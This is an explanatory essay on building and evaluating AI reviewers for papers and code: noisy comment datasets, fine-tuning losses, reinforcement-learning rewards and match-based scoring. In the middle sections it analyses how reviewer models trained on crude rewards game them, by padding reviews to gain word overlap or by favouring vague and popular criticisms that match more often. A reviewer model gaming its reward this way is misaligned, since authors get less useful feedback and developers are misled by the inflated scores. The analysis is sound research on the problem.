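When the PhD students checked the flags, they confirmed 81.40% of those from disputes between reviewers, but only 66.83% of those from disputes with authors. For disputes with authors, the rate was 79.76% on accepted papers but 50.03% on rejected papers, about what you would expect from choosing at random between the reviewer and the authors.

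The X-ray paper shows how this can happen. The authors reply to reviewer 2 that the missed cases are in the appendix. If the chair accepts the paper and writes that the reply settled the matter, the complaint is clearly wrong. If the chair instead rejects the paper because of the single hospital and never mentions the missed cases, a reader may side with the reviewer because the meta-review is negative, even though the chair gave no view on this complaint. CoCoReviewBench reports that its checkers tended to side with the reviewer when a meta-review was negative overall. The 50% therefore partly reflects two ways of reading a vague text, and the checkers' reading was not necessarily right.

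Vague meta-reviews are common. An AI judge rated how well they addressed the main disputed points, and the average score was 2.58 out of 5 for papers with one to four flagged comments and 2.85 for papers with five or more. The team therefore describes the meta-review as a coarse signal.

This method also misses errors that nobody disputes. Authors may let a false complaint pass to stay on good terms with the reviewer or to save space for something else. The 36.76% figure is the share of reviews in which authors objected to a comment and a model labeled the objection valid based on the meta-review. The true share of reviews with a wrong comment could be higher or lower. I would trust the accuracy of the reviewer-dispute figure more, but it covers far fewer comments.

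### Checking every comment against the paper

Ryu and colleagues judged comments without waiting for anyone to dispute them. They call a weakness misinformed if it is incorrect or rests on an incorrect premise about the paper, and a question misinformed if the paper already answers it. Reviewer 2's complaint about the missed cases is a misinformed weakness, but if the reviewer had instead asked "How many cases does the program miss?", it would have been a misinformed question.

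Fifteen graduate students in AI, in groups of three, spent 244 hours on the reviews of 40 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2023. Each group picked eight papers in its own area, and all three members gave every point in the reviews a rating from 1 to 5 without seeing each other's ratings. The final label was usually the middle rating, but the members discussed the few points on which they remained far apart. Among the 657 points, 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed.

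These rates are well above the 6% of clusters that *CoCoReviewBench* dropped. Part of the gap is probably due to errors that authors never contested. The definitions also differ, since a weakness counts as misinformed if it has one false premise, even if the rest of it is sound. The students also did not find the task easy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the median group reached 0.489 and the best 0.663.

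The students disagreed partly because reviewers often mix true and false statements. A reviewer might write that the X-ray study is unconvincing because it used one hospital and didn't report missed cases. The first reason is true and the second false, so one student might rate the criticism 4 and another 2. Ryu and colleagues therefore had a language model break each argument into its premises, including unstated ones. A logic program checked that the premises implied the conclusion, and another model call checked that they still represented what the reviewer meant. The students then rated 1,748 premises one by one.

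Judging premises instead of whole arguments also helped language models find misinformed points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised the F1 score for arguments, which accounts for both missed and false detections, from 0.137 to 0.466. That was still too low to clean a dataset without human help, although the study's eight models date from 2025 or earlier. The study did not measure whether a criticism was important, so the complaint about the colours in the graph could count as well informed.

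### What a second committee would have said

The two NeurIPS experiments are the best evidence of how much the choice of reviewers matters, because in each one, two committees independently reviewed the same randomly chosen papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer and colleagues report the second.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
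|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Committees reached different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. The 2021 total counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers. In 24 cases, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Many of the other disagreements concerned borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases in which a chair had marked the decision as one that could go either way, disagreement fell to 16.0%.

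Running a conference twice is expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate this randomness from ordinary records. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ICLR data from 2017 to 2025, and its simulation for 2021 closely matches the 23.0% that NeurIPS observed.

Cortes and Lawrence also looked at the scores behind the decisions. They treated the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

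score = quality of paper *i* + general leniency of reviewer *j* + reviewer *j*'s particular opinion of paper *i*

"Quality" here just means whatever the reviewers of a paper have in common. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for particular opinion. After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share. The model predicts a correlation of 0.50 between two reviewers' corrected scores, and the observed correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.55.

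These results concern scores and decisions, and reviewers can agree about a paper's faults but disagree about whether to accept it. A result from 2021 comes closer to comments, because it concerns papers that reviewers flagged for ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 of the papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only 3 in common.

The comments on which all reviewers agree are not necessarily the best. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to the number of references. They would agree perfectly and both be wrong. A complaint that only one reviewer makes may be a matter of taste, or that reviewer may be the only one who understood the statistics.

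### Noise in code comments

Researchers who collect code review comments talk more about "noise" than about wrong comments. They use the word for several faults, most of them unrelated to whether the reviewer was right.

*Too Noisy To Learn* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) inspected 270 comments from the training data of CodeReviewer, a 2022 collection that many later studies reused. Comments counted as valid if they clearly asked for a change that would improve the code, and as noisy if they were unclear or asked for no change. The study found 98 noisy comments (36%), including "Why do we have this flag?" One valid comment told the programmer how to write a line more simply. An earlier study, *Code Review Automation* (2024), found noise in about 25% of the examples it inspected from several mined datasets, although the people who built those datasets had already tried to filter out comments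 by bots.

Calling the question about the flag noisy is a decision about what an AI reviewer should do. The question may still have been excellent reviewing, and it may have made the programmer realise that the flag was unnecessary. Ryu and colleagues would ask whether the paper already answers a question, whereas Liu and colleagues exclude a question simply because it doesn't request a change. Under Liu and colleagues' standard, a clear request for a change is valid even if the change would break the program.

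Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) make much the same point in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*. They sampled 383 comments from the same training data and found 184 (48%) unsuitable for teaching a model to give useful feedback on a code change.

| Problem | Comments |
|---|---|
| No action requested, such as a question or a remark | 98 |
| Depends on information outside the lines shown | 61 |
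| Unclear or unsure | 25 |

The 61 comments in the middle row account for most of the difference from Liu and colleagues' 36%. Without them, the share is 32%. These comments may be good, but the reviewer relied on another part of the file or on knowledge of the project, and the dataset contains only a few changed lines. A model trained on such an example can't learn how the reviewer found the problem, so it learns to guess. Deleting the comments or giving the model the rest of the code would solve this, but the second option would keep comments that may be among the most valuable.

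Automatic cleaning can also discard many valid comments. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label their sample, 85% of the comments it kept were valid, up from 64% in the original data, but it kept only 37% of the valid comments. Applied to the full training set, it cut 117,739 examples to 39,625. Llama 3 kept 85% of the valid comments but let more noise through. Centellas-Claros and colleagues added their list of problems to the instructions and found no consistent improvement. These are old models, and current ones may well do better, but someone has to decide first whether a question is a good comment, because a better model can't settle that.

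### Adding problems that reviewers missed

Filtering can remove comments but can't fill gaps, so Zhang, Yu and colleagues added new comments to *AACR-Bench*. They took 1,119 discussion threads from the 200 pull requests and had a language model summarise any confirmed problem in each, which produced 391 issues from human reviewers. Then six language models reviewed the same changes, each through two review systems. After removing duplicates, the researchers gave 2,145 AI comments to 80 software engineers. Two engineers checked each comment separately, and a core team of six settled disagreements.

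The engineers accepted 1,114 issues that the human reviewers had not raised, almost three times the number the humans had raised. About half of the AI comments were rejected, so including them all unchecked would have added many mistakes to the reference.

The human reviewers and the models found mostly different issues. The models found only 31 of the 391 human issues. Of the 1,145 issues that any model found, 1,027 were each found by only one of the six models. When searches overlap this little, many issues usually remain to be found, and the researchers say a complete list is still out of reach. Experts who repeatedly searched the 50 pull requests in *CodeReviewBench* had the same experience.

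The additions also change what counts as an issue on the list, because the engineers judged whether a comment was correct, which is a less strict test than whether a busy reviewer would have bothered to write it. In the combined list, 626 of the 1,505 issues concern maintainability and readability, such as a function that is empty for no stated reason, and human reviewers may have seen some of these and let them go. The list also has a very useful label for how much of the project a reviewer would need to see. About half of the issues (754) are visible in the changed lines alone, 518 require the whole file, and 233 require other files or information about the pull request. With these labels, a developer can keep the comments that Centellas-Claros and colleagues would have had to exclude, and supply the missing context.

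### What each remedy does to the record

Some of these remedies leave the record of reviewers' behaviour intact, while others replace it with somebody's standard.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all reviewers of a paper | Gaps in one person's review | Errors, and problems everyone missed | A record of the whole panel |
| Score only topics that humans covered | Unfair penalties on other topics | Missed problems within a covered topic | The same record, used more cautiously |
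| Remove comments that lost a dispute | Errors that someone contested | Uncontested errors, and wrong verdicts | A standard based on meta-reviews |
| Remove unclear comments or those requesting no action | Examples that teach vague comments | Clear but wrong requests | A standard of usefulness |
| Add checked comments | Gaps | Problems that nobody has found yet | A standard set by the checkers |

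Pooling reviewers' comments is the safest place to start, because it invents nothing and needs no judgement about who was right. Scoring AI comments only on topics the human reviewers covered also takes little effort. CoCoReviewBench found that AI comments on topics missing from the human reviews got systematically lower scores, and skipping those topics removes the penalty. But skipping them would not help an AI reviewer that noticed the shared patients, because the human reviewers had covered experimental design without mentioning them. It also gives an AI reviewer no credit for an excellent point on a topic the humans ignored.

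Removing disputed comments makes sense for an adviser but is a mistake for a forecaster. Even for an adviser, I would not remove a comment on a rejected paper just because it is disputed, since the checkers agreed with only half of the dispute labels on those papers. Marking the comment as unresolved instead has little downside.

Some researchers rewrite the comments. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) uses a language model to make mined comments clearer and more concise, and *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) also includes civility among its criteria. A rewritten comment may be a better training example, but no reviewer wrote it, and rewriting can't make a false criticism true. The summaries in *AACR-Bench* have the same drawback, though the researchers checked 300 of them and found 95% correct. *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review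 with Large Language Models* (2024) instead keeps the original wording, selects comments that probably led to a fix, and treats them as the correct answers. A fix is evidence that the programmer took the comment seriously, but the comment may still have been wrong.

None of this requires deleting the original comments. *CoCoReviewBench* labels incorrect comments as well as filtering them out of its references, so a forecaster can train on all 134,800 items and an adviser on the 108,600 that remain after merging and filtering. If a later check shows that reviewer 2 was right about the missed cases, changing one label restores the comment.

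## Training a model on reviewers' comments

Developers usually turn an archive of comments into an AI reviewer by supervised fine-tuning. They take a language model that can already read and write, show it a paper or code change, and adjust it so that the comments the human reviewer wrote become more probable. The quantity to minimise is the loss:

loss = −log p(human comments | paper or code)

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The loss is therefore a sum over the words of the review, each predicted from the paper and the words before it. It doesn't depend on whether a comment is true, so each word of Reviewer 2's false complaint about the missed cases counts as much as each word of the sound objection to using a single hospital.

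The loss also covers the point where the review ends, so if a reviewer lists two weaknesses and overlooks a third, training raises the probability of listing two and stopping. The model thus learns to omit the kinds of weaknesses that human reviewers overlook.

### A flaw that one reviewer in five would raise

Suppose 20% of qualified reviewers would point out the shared patients in the X-ray paper. Three reviewers would then all miss this flaw about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51), so the three who missed it were not unusually careless.

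Let *q* be the probability that the model raises the flaw. Averaged over many reviewers, this decision contributes the following to the loss:

−0.2 log *q* − 0.8 log(1 − *q*)

With natural logarithms, the loss is lowest at *q* = 0.2, where it is 0.50, so a model that imitates the reviewers perfectly raises the flaw in one review out of five. A model that raised it in 90% of its reviews would be much more useful to authors, but its loss would be 1.86, and further training would push it back towards 20%.

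The review a user sees also depends on how the developer generates text from the model. Sampling picks each word at random in proportion to its probability, so a flaw with a 20% chance of being raised appears in about 20% of reviews. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next word. If a single word determined whether the review raised the flaw or moved on, moving on would have a probability of 80%, so greedy decoding would leave the flaw out every time. In practice, the choice is spread over many words, so a rare point can occasionally appear.

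Pooling several samples usually recovers the flaw. If each review has a 20% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of ten independent reviews does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. But pooling also collects mistakes. If the paper can be misread in twenty ways, and 5% of reviewers make each misreading, a single review contains one misreading on average. Each misreading has a 40% chance of appearing in at least one of ten reviews (1 − 0.95^10), so the pooled list contains about eight on average.

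Counting how often each point comes up doesn't separate the two kinds. If 30% of reviewers overlook the appendix and complain about the missed cases, about three of the ten samples will include that complaint and about two will mention the shared patients. Ranking by frequency would then put the false complaint first.

### When a copy can beat the original

An imitator can sometimes do better than the people it imitates. Psychologists found this out decades before language models, using simple formulas.

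Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. They judged 861 patients from only 11 personality questionnaire scores per patient. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The formula still agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologist did in 25 of the 29 cases. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their formulas. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists in 79% of the comparisons.

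An equation in the paper gives the source of the gain:

gain = *G* *R*e (1 − *R*s) − *C* √(1 − *R*e²) √(1 − *R*s²)

*R*e measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis (0.46), and *R*s how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings (0.77). *G* is the correlation between those two sums (0.68). *C* is the correlation between what the sums leave unexplained in the diagnosis and in the ratings (0.08). The term before the minus sign, about 0.07, is the gain from applying the psychologist's policy consistently. The term after it, about 0.05, is the loss from leaving out whatever the psychologist saw that a weighted sum can't express. The difference between the two terms is how much better the formula predicts the diagnosis than the psychologist does.

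Fitting a formula to a psychologist's judgements only removes errors that vary from one judgement to the next. If all the psychologists gave too much weight to the same questionnaire score, their formulas would too. Goldberg illustrates this limit with a warning from Cronbach and Gleser. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, which was better than modelling a typical one. A formula fitted to that average reached only 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random error.

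Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, put five such studies side by side and asked whether the formulas had really captured the experts' skill. For comparison, Dawes and a colleague built formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each piece of information counted for or against, and others with equal weights. These are the average correlations with the right answer:

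| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses, set by the experimenters | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

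The models beat the judges in all five studies, but random weights did about as well as the models and equal weights did better. The judges' choice of weights therefore added little. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one example, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula combining the recorded features did.

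This is encouraging for recommendations on papers, because a model that predicts the average score leaves out most of the personal opinion that Cortes and Lawrence found in reviewers' scores.

Comments are a harder case because a reviewer's main job is to notice things, whereas Goldberg's psychologists were given the 11 scores. Comments also can't be averaged. Taking the model's most likely output removes rare insights as well as rare mistakes. Sampling keeps both, so the model is then about as good as a reviewer picked at random. Neither method removes mistakes that most reviewers make.

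### OpenReviewer and similar systems

In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on a large set of paper reviews. They collected 36,000 papers and 141,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, starting with 2022, and used the earliest available version of each paper. They dropped the longest and shortest 1% of texts and kept only reviews whose writers rated their own confidence as roughly "confident, but not absolutely certain" or higher, which left 79,000 reviews. The confidence filter relies on reviewers' self-ratings, and nobody checked the comments themselves.

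They also cut off the appendices, which matters for complaints like reviewer 2's. The shortened X-ray paper doesn't include the missed cases, so the model would learn the complaint from an example in which it looks true. It might then make the same complaint about a user's paper that has a table of missed cases in an appendix.

The model itself was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Training went through the data three times and took 34 hours on 64 graphics processors. Each example included reviewing guidelines and the review form of the conference in question. Idahl and Ahmadi then tested the system on 400 later papers, with recommendations converted to a scale from 1 to 10:

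| | Average recommendation | Same as at least one human reviewer's | Average distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.4 | | |
| OpenReviewer | 5.4 | 55.5% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 23.8% | 2.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 | 15.5% | 2.77 |

The general-purpose models of 2024 gave nearly every paper a high score, and fine-tuning corrected this. It is less clear whether OpenReviewer can tell a strong paper from a weak one. The human recommendations averaged 5.4, with a spread of 1.2. If that spread is a standard deviation and the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a program that gave every paper 5.4 would, like OpenReviewer, have been off by about 1 on average.

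GPT-4o compared the text of pairs of reviews and judged which was closer to the human reviews. OpenReviewer won 60% of the comparisons with GPT-4o's own reviews and lost 30%. It won 76% against a version of Llama almost nine times its size. These are good results for the descriptive target of matching human reviews. But Idahl and Ahmadi have a normative purpose, to help authors find weaknesses before submission, and they acknowledge that similarity to human reviews may not mean quality. They also used greedy decoding in the test, so a flaw that one reviewer in five would raise had little chance of appearing.

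Two other systems use the same basic method. CycleReviewer is the reviewing half of a project that simulates research from drafting to review, and its judgements served as the reward for training a model that writes papers. A bias that CycleReviewer copied from reviewers could therefore end up in the papers too. DeepReviewer's training examples contain a long written analysis before each review, so the model learns to write both. Because a language model helped to write these analyses, they are not a record of how any reviewer thought.

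### Rewarding reviews instead of copying them

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several reviews of the same paper, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring reviews more probable. What the model learns therefore depends on what the scores measure, and it no longer has to reproduce a particular human text. Wu and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which they think mainly teaches style and structure.

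*REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) uses a reward built from nine measurements. Eight are the shares of sentences that do a certain thing, such as criticise, give an example, praise, or suggest a solution. The ninth uses METEOR to measure word overlap between the review and the manuscript. None of the nine measures whether a criticism is correct. The comment "The authors do not report missed cases and should add a table" would earn credit as both a criticism and a suggestion, even if the manuscript did report them.

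Taechoyotin and Acuna trained one model with equal weights on all nine measures and another with weights derived from people's votes between pairs of reviews. In the vote-derived weights, 8.67 of the 9 available points went to word overlap with the manuscript and almost none to criticism. The model trained with those weights wrote long, redundant reviews, as one would expect, since a longer review can include more of the manuscript's words. Taechoyotin and Acuna preferred the reviews from the equal-weights model.

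Both models received more than twice the average reward of human reviews, but training had maximised the same kind of measurement. Taechoyotin and Acuna did not run a blinded expert evaluation, which they say is needed.

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, combined a score and a judge:

reward = 0.5 × (closeness to the human score, less penalties for missing sections) + 0.5 × (judge's verdict)

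Closeness is exp(−(*s* − *ŝ*)² / 2σ²), where *s* is the average human score and *ŝ* is the model's. It equals 1 for a perfect prediction and falls towards 0 as the prediction gets worse. The judge's verdict is 1 if another language model ranks the new review above a reference review and 0 otherwise. For many papers, the reference was a language model's summary of the human reviews.

The team fine-tuned the model on existing reviews before reinforcement learning. Without that step, the model ended up scoring almost every paper around 6, a safe guess because most papers' average human scores lie between 5 and 6. On 472 ICLR papers, reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and human scores from 0.34 to 0.63, so the model's ranking of papers became much closer to the human ranking.

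The team also tried dropping the judge and rewarding only the score and the format. They reported that relying on score agreement alone produced "overly generic reviews" without much analysis. An AI judge rated analytical depth at 3.99 out of 5 before reinforcement learning, 3.96 after training without the judge's part of the reward, and 4.18 after training with it. This makes sense, because a reward for the right score is the same whatever text comes before it. The judge improved the text, but it was also a language model comparing one review with another, and no human experts checked the results.

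Newer rewards still include score agreement. *ProReviewer* (2026) combines it with measures of content quality and completeness. A review gets full marks for completeness if it has a summary, a strength, a weakness and an overall score, even if the weakness is vague.

### Why a reward for matches can favour vague comments

A developer could also reward the model for each comment that matches one by a human reviewer. The model would then do best by always making the comments that earn the most reward, whereas the imitation loss is lowest when the model gives the shared-patients comment a probability of 20%.

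Suppose the model gets one point for each comment that matches a reviewer's and may make only a few comments. The shared-patients comment scores 0.2 points on average against a single reviewer. If 40% of reviewers ask for more recent baselines, that request scores 0.4, so the model makes it instead. If the reward also subtracts a point for every unmatched comment, the shared-patients comment scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and the model does better by leaving it out.

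Training also rewards vague wording if the program that decides on matches is lenient. Suppose that 20%, 30% and 40% of reviewers, independently of each other, raise three particular problems with an evaluation. The comment "the evaluation is too limited" might pass as a match for any of them. The chance that a reviewer raises at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 66%, so the vague comment is more likely to match than any specific one. A strict definition of a match, under which both comments must raise the same criticism of the same part of the work, removes most of this advantage but doesn't reduce the advantage of popular complaints.

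This argument follows from how the reward is calculated. The ReviewRL result supports it only indirectly, because that result concerns matching scores rather than comments. Many systems penalise the model for moving too far from its fine-tuned version, which would weaken the effect.

One remedy is to write separate criteria for each flaw. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, start from a model fine-tuned on about 40,000 criticisms, which GPT-5.4 had rewritten to be more specific with the help of the authors' replies. The model receives a paper and a type of weakness to look for, states what is wrong, and suggests a revision. For the reinforcement stage, GPT-5.4 looked at several of the model's attempts alongside good answers and wrote a rubric for that paper and weakness. Breaking a hard requirement in the rubric gives a reward of zero. The researchers compared this with simpler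 rewards, using GPT-5.4 as the judge:

| Training | Overall score for criticisms | Overall score for suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Reward from one rubric for all papers | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Reward from an AI judge without a rubric | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Reward from a rubric for each flaw | 69.3 | 73.4 |

Reinforcement with a general rubric was hardly better than none, which fits the idea that general criteria can't reward a comment for being specific. GPT-5.4 was involved in the data, rubrics, rewards and grading, so the size of the gains is uncertain. But human raters who compared the finished system with others on 200 examples mostly agreed with GPT-5.4's preferences. They rated it about level with GPT-5.1 on technical accuracy (49.6, where 50 is a tie) and ahead on how useful its suggestions were for revision. In a separate check of 175 examples, 28% of the system's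 outputs contained a technical error, and specific comments are easier to act on even when they are wrong.

### Rewriting 176,613 code comments

Code researchers have put more work into improving the comments before training. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* starts from the 176,613 comments that Li and colleagues collected. Llama 3.1 70B first wrote its own version of a perfect comment on each code change, then used it as a guide to score the real comment from 1 to 10 for relevance, clarity and conciseness, and to note whether it was civil. Two of the researchers also rated 100 of the comments, and their ratings agreed well with the model's.

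The pipeline discarded 5,895 comments with a relevance score below 4, such as "Same here etc :)", because rewording could not make them more relevant. It then produced two versions of the remaining 170,718. For CuREV, Llama rewrote every comment to be clear, concise and civil. For CuREV+, 92,894 good comments stayed unchanged and Llama rewrote the other 77,824, each time with ten good human comments as style examples.

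| | Original | CuREV | CuREV+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 7.71 | 8.96 | 8.95 |
| Conciseness | 6.89 | 8.05 | 8.53 |
| Comments that request or suggest an action | 62.6% | 90.2% | 92.2% |
| Comments that only describe something | 12.8% | 0.95% | 1.91% |

CuREV's real gains are about 16% in clarity and 17% in conciseness. The paper reports 30% and 4%, but its own breakdown by type of comment shows that it must have swapped the two original averages. The same model rewrote and scored the comments, which may have inflated both gains.

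CuREV lost most of the variety of human writing. About 126,000 of its comments, or 74%, begin with the word "consider". In CuREV+ that share falls to about 6%, and openings such as "can we", "should we" and "I think" are common again.

The rewriting sometimes also changed the advice, although the instructions were to preserve the message. One reviewer, swearing about the ID system, asked whether the code should use −1 or 0 for an invalid ID. CuREV turned the question into a recommendation to return 0 instead of −1, while CuREV+ suggested returning a more explicit value or raising an exception instead. Comments that only describe something nearly disappeared after the rewriting, which suggests that such changes were common.

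The researchers fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model on each version of the comments, using the same 20,000 code changes divided into training and test sets. The BLEU score, which measures shared wording, rose from 7.71 for the original comments to 11.26 for CuREV and 11.05 for CuREV+. But they scored each model against comments from its own version of the data. If three quarters of the right answers begin with "consider", a model can raise its score by starting the same way. The higher scores show that rewritten comments are easier to predict, but they leave open whether the trained models found more real problems.

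A second experiment is better evidence of usefulness, although it involved no training. The researchers gave a model the code and a comment, asked it to make the requested change, and compared the result with the programmer's own change, which was the same for all three versions of the comment. The model reproduced that change exactly in only about 2% of 20,000 cases: 408 with the original comments, 445 with CuREV and 463 with CuREV+. A looser measure of code similarity rose from 0.36 with the original comments to 0.44 with CuREV and 0.49 with CuREV+. The rewritten comments were easier to follow, perhaps because Llama had been given the code and could name the variable that the reviewer had called "this".

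### What to train on for each target

If the target is descriptive, the developer keeps every comment and can add known details about the reviewer to the input, such as the conference, the year, and the reviewer's confidence and score. The model then learns p(comments | paper, reviewer) rather than a mixture over all reviewers. To forecast a panel, the developer draws three different reviewers and samples a review from each. OpenReviewer does a little of this by including each conference's review form. But its confidence filter makes it less descriptive, because authors also receive comments from reviewers who are unsure.

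A developer who wants a model to write the comments reviewers should write has to filter the training comments for validity and importance, which scores for clarity and civility don't measure. The developer can then rewrite the remaining comments, provided someone checks that their meaning hasn't changed.

Training also has to account for what reviewers don't mention. Ma and colleagues ask their model about one type of weakness at a time, so it doesn't learn to ignore other types just because a reviewer failed to mention them. But their training data contain only weaknesses that reviewers raised, with no examples where the right answer is that nothing is wrong. The model still declined to criticise in 78.3% of 360 test cases where the paper did not support the criticism. An obvious next step would be to add checked examples of sound work.

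Even with clean data, a model will miss some flaws in any one review, so it makes sense to generate many comments and then check and rank them. In the earlier example, one sampled review had a 20% chance of mentioning the shared patients and contained one misreading on average, while ten pooled reviews had an 89% chance and about eight misreadings. If a checker kept 90% of valid comments and 20% of invalid ones, the filtered list would include the shared patients about 80% of the time, four times as often as a single review, with between one and two misreadings. Most of this benefit depends on the checker's ability to distinguish valid comments from invalid ones, which it can't learn from imitation alone.

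## Scoring by matches with human comments

The quickest way to test an AI reviewer is to compare its comments with the ones human reviewers wrote about the same paper or code change. Two fractions summarise the result:

coverage = reference comments that match an AI comment ÷ all reference comments

precision against the reference = AI comments that match a reference comment ÷ all AI comments

Wu notes that the two numerators can differ, because several AI comments may match the same human one. Suppose an AI reviewer makes four comments on the X-ray paper. Two are about the single hospital, one criticising the abstract and the other the conclusion. The third is about the shared patients, and the fourth is about CT scans. The human reviewers made three different complaints, and the AI matched only the one about the single hospital, so coverage is 1/3 and precision is 2/4. Researchers often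 combine the two in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage), or 0.4 here. The valuable comment about shared patients lowers that score as much as the pointless one about CT scans.

The formulas don't define what counts as a match. Researchers have tried counting shared words, comparing embeddings, asking an AI judge and running software tests.

### Counting shared words

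BLEU counts the word sequences that two texts share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Both take little compute and give the same score every time, but they can miss an obvious match.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a library for writing Telegram bots. A programmer had changed a function that checks whether a keyboard layout is valid. The human reviewer pointed out that the function looked inside the first row before checking that the rows were lists, so the input `[1]` would crash it. OpenAI's Codex made the same objection and gave the same input as one of its examples. The similarity between the two comments was scored at 0 out of 100 on BLEU and 7 on ROUGE-L.

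Word overlap also rewards an AI reviewer for sounding like a human one. *CoCoReviewBench* compared 18 models with a human reviewer, using word overlap and an AI judge's marks from 1 to 5. Grounding is how clearly a comment identifies a problem in a specific part of the paper, and verifiability is whether a reader could check the comment from the reasons or references it gives.

| | BLEU | ROUGE-L | "Correctness" | Grounding | Verifiability |
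|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 2.73 | 17.54 | 3.55 | 3.75 | 2.38 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 2.27 | 17.68 | 3.47 | 3.23 | 2.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 12.48 | 3.91 | 4.67 | 3.16 |

OpenReviewer's BLEU score is almost three times GPT-5.2's, and its ROUGE-L score is slightly better than the human reviewer's. This is unsurprising, since OpenReviewer learned its phrasing from human reviews. But the judge scored GPT-5.2 higher on all three criteria, by more than a point on grounding and verifiability. A developer choosing between the two models by word overlap would have picked the one whose comments were vaguer and harder to check.

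The "correctness" column still measures agreement with people. The judge compared each model's comments with the human comments on the same topic, after the team had removed the human comments that lost a dispute. Nobody checked whether the model's comments were true. On the X-ray paper, a judge following these instructions could give the shared-patients comment a low mark for correctness because no human made it. The judge, GPT-5-Mini, might also prefer the style of GPT-5.2, which comes from the same developer.

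When the team then used the comments it had judged wrong as the reference, the gap in "correctness" between human and AI reviewers narrowed substantially. This suggests that the AI reviewers repeat some of the humans' mistakes.

### Embeddings and AI judges

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program compares the lists for two comments and counts them as a match if their similarity is above some threshold. The two Telegram comments scored 55 out of 100, which is much higher than their BLEU score but not clearly a match. Embeddings can also give too high a score to two comments that discuss the same figure but say different things about it.

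To decide what a match should require, Kim and colleagues divided each review item into a target (the part of the paper it is about), a criticism and the evidence for it. Two items can then be similar at four levels:

| Level | Example | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Different targets | One item is about Figure 2, the other about the abstract | No |
| Same target, different criticism | Figure 2 lacks error bars; Figure 2 has an inaccessible colour scheme | No |
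| Same target and criticism, different evidence | Both say Figure 2 lacks error bars, but they quote different sentences | Yes |
| Same target, criticism and evidence | Near-paraphrases | Yes |

The researchers labelled 164 pairs of items by hand, 70 of them matches, and used these to compare methods. Two embedding models classified 77.4% and 80.5% of the pairs correctly, but these figures overstate their accuracy because the researchers had chosen the threshold on the same pairs. Six AI judges, which could also read the paper, its images and its supplementary files, classified between 89.0% and 92.7% correctly. The researchers chose GPT-5.4, which correctly distinguished matches from non-matches in 92.7% of cases and identified the exact level in 83.5%.

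AI judges can disagree with each other, though. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) used one to compare eight models' comments on pull requests with human comments. The judge reached an agreement score of 0.75 in validation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a check with a second AI judge gave only 0.616. Kumar's scorer also pairs comments one to one, so a vague comment such as "the error handling is weak" can match only one human comment, not three. This removes part of the incentive for vagueness that rewarding matches creates.

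### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge that is right 93% of the time can still greatly overcount matches, because the great majority of pairs don't match. If it wrongly marks even a small share of those pairs as matches, the false matches can outnumber the real ones.

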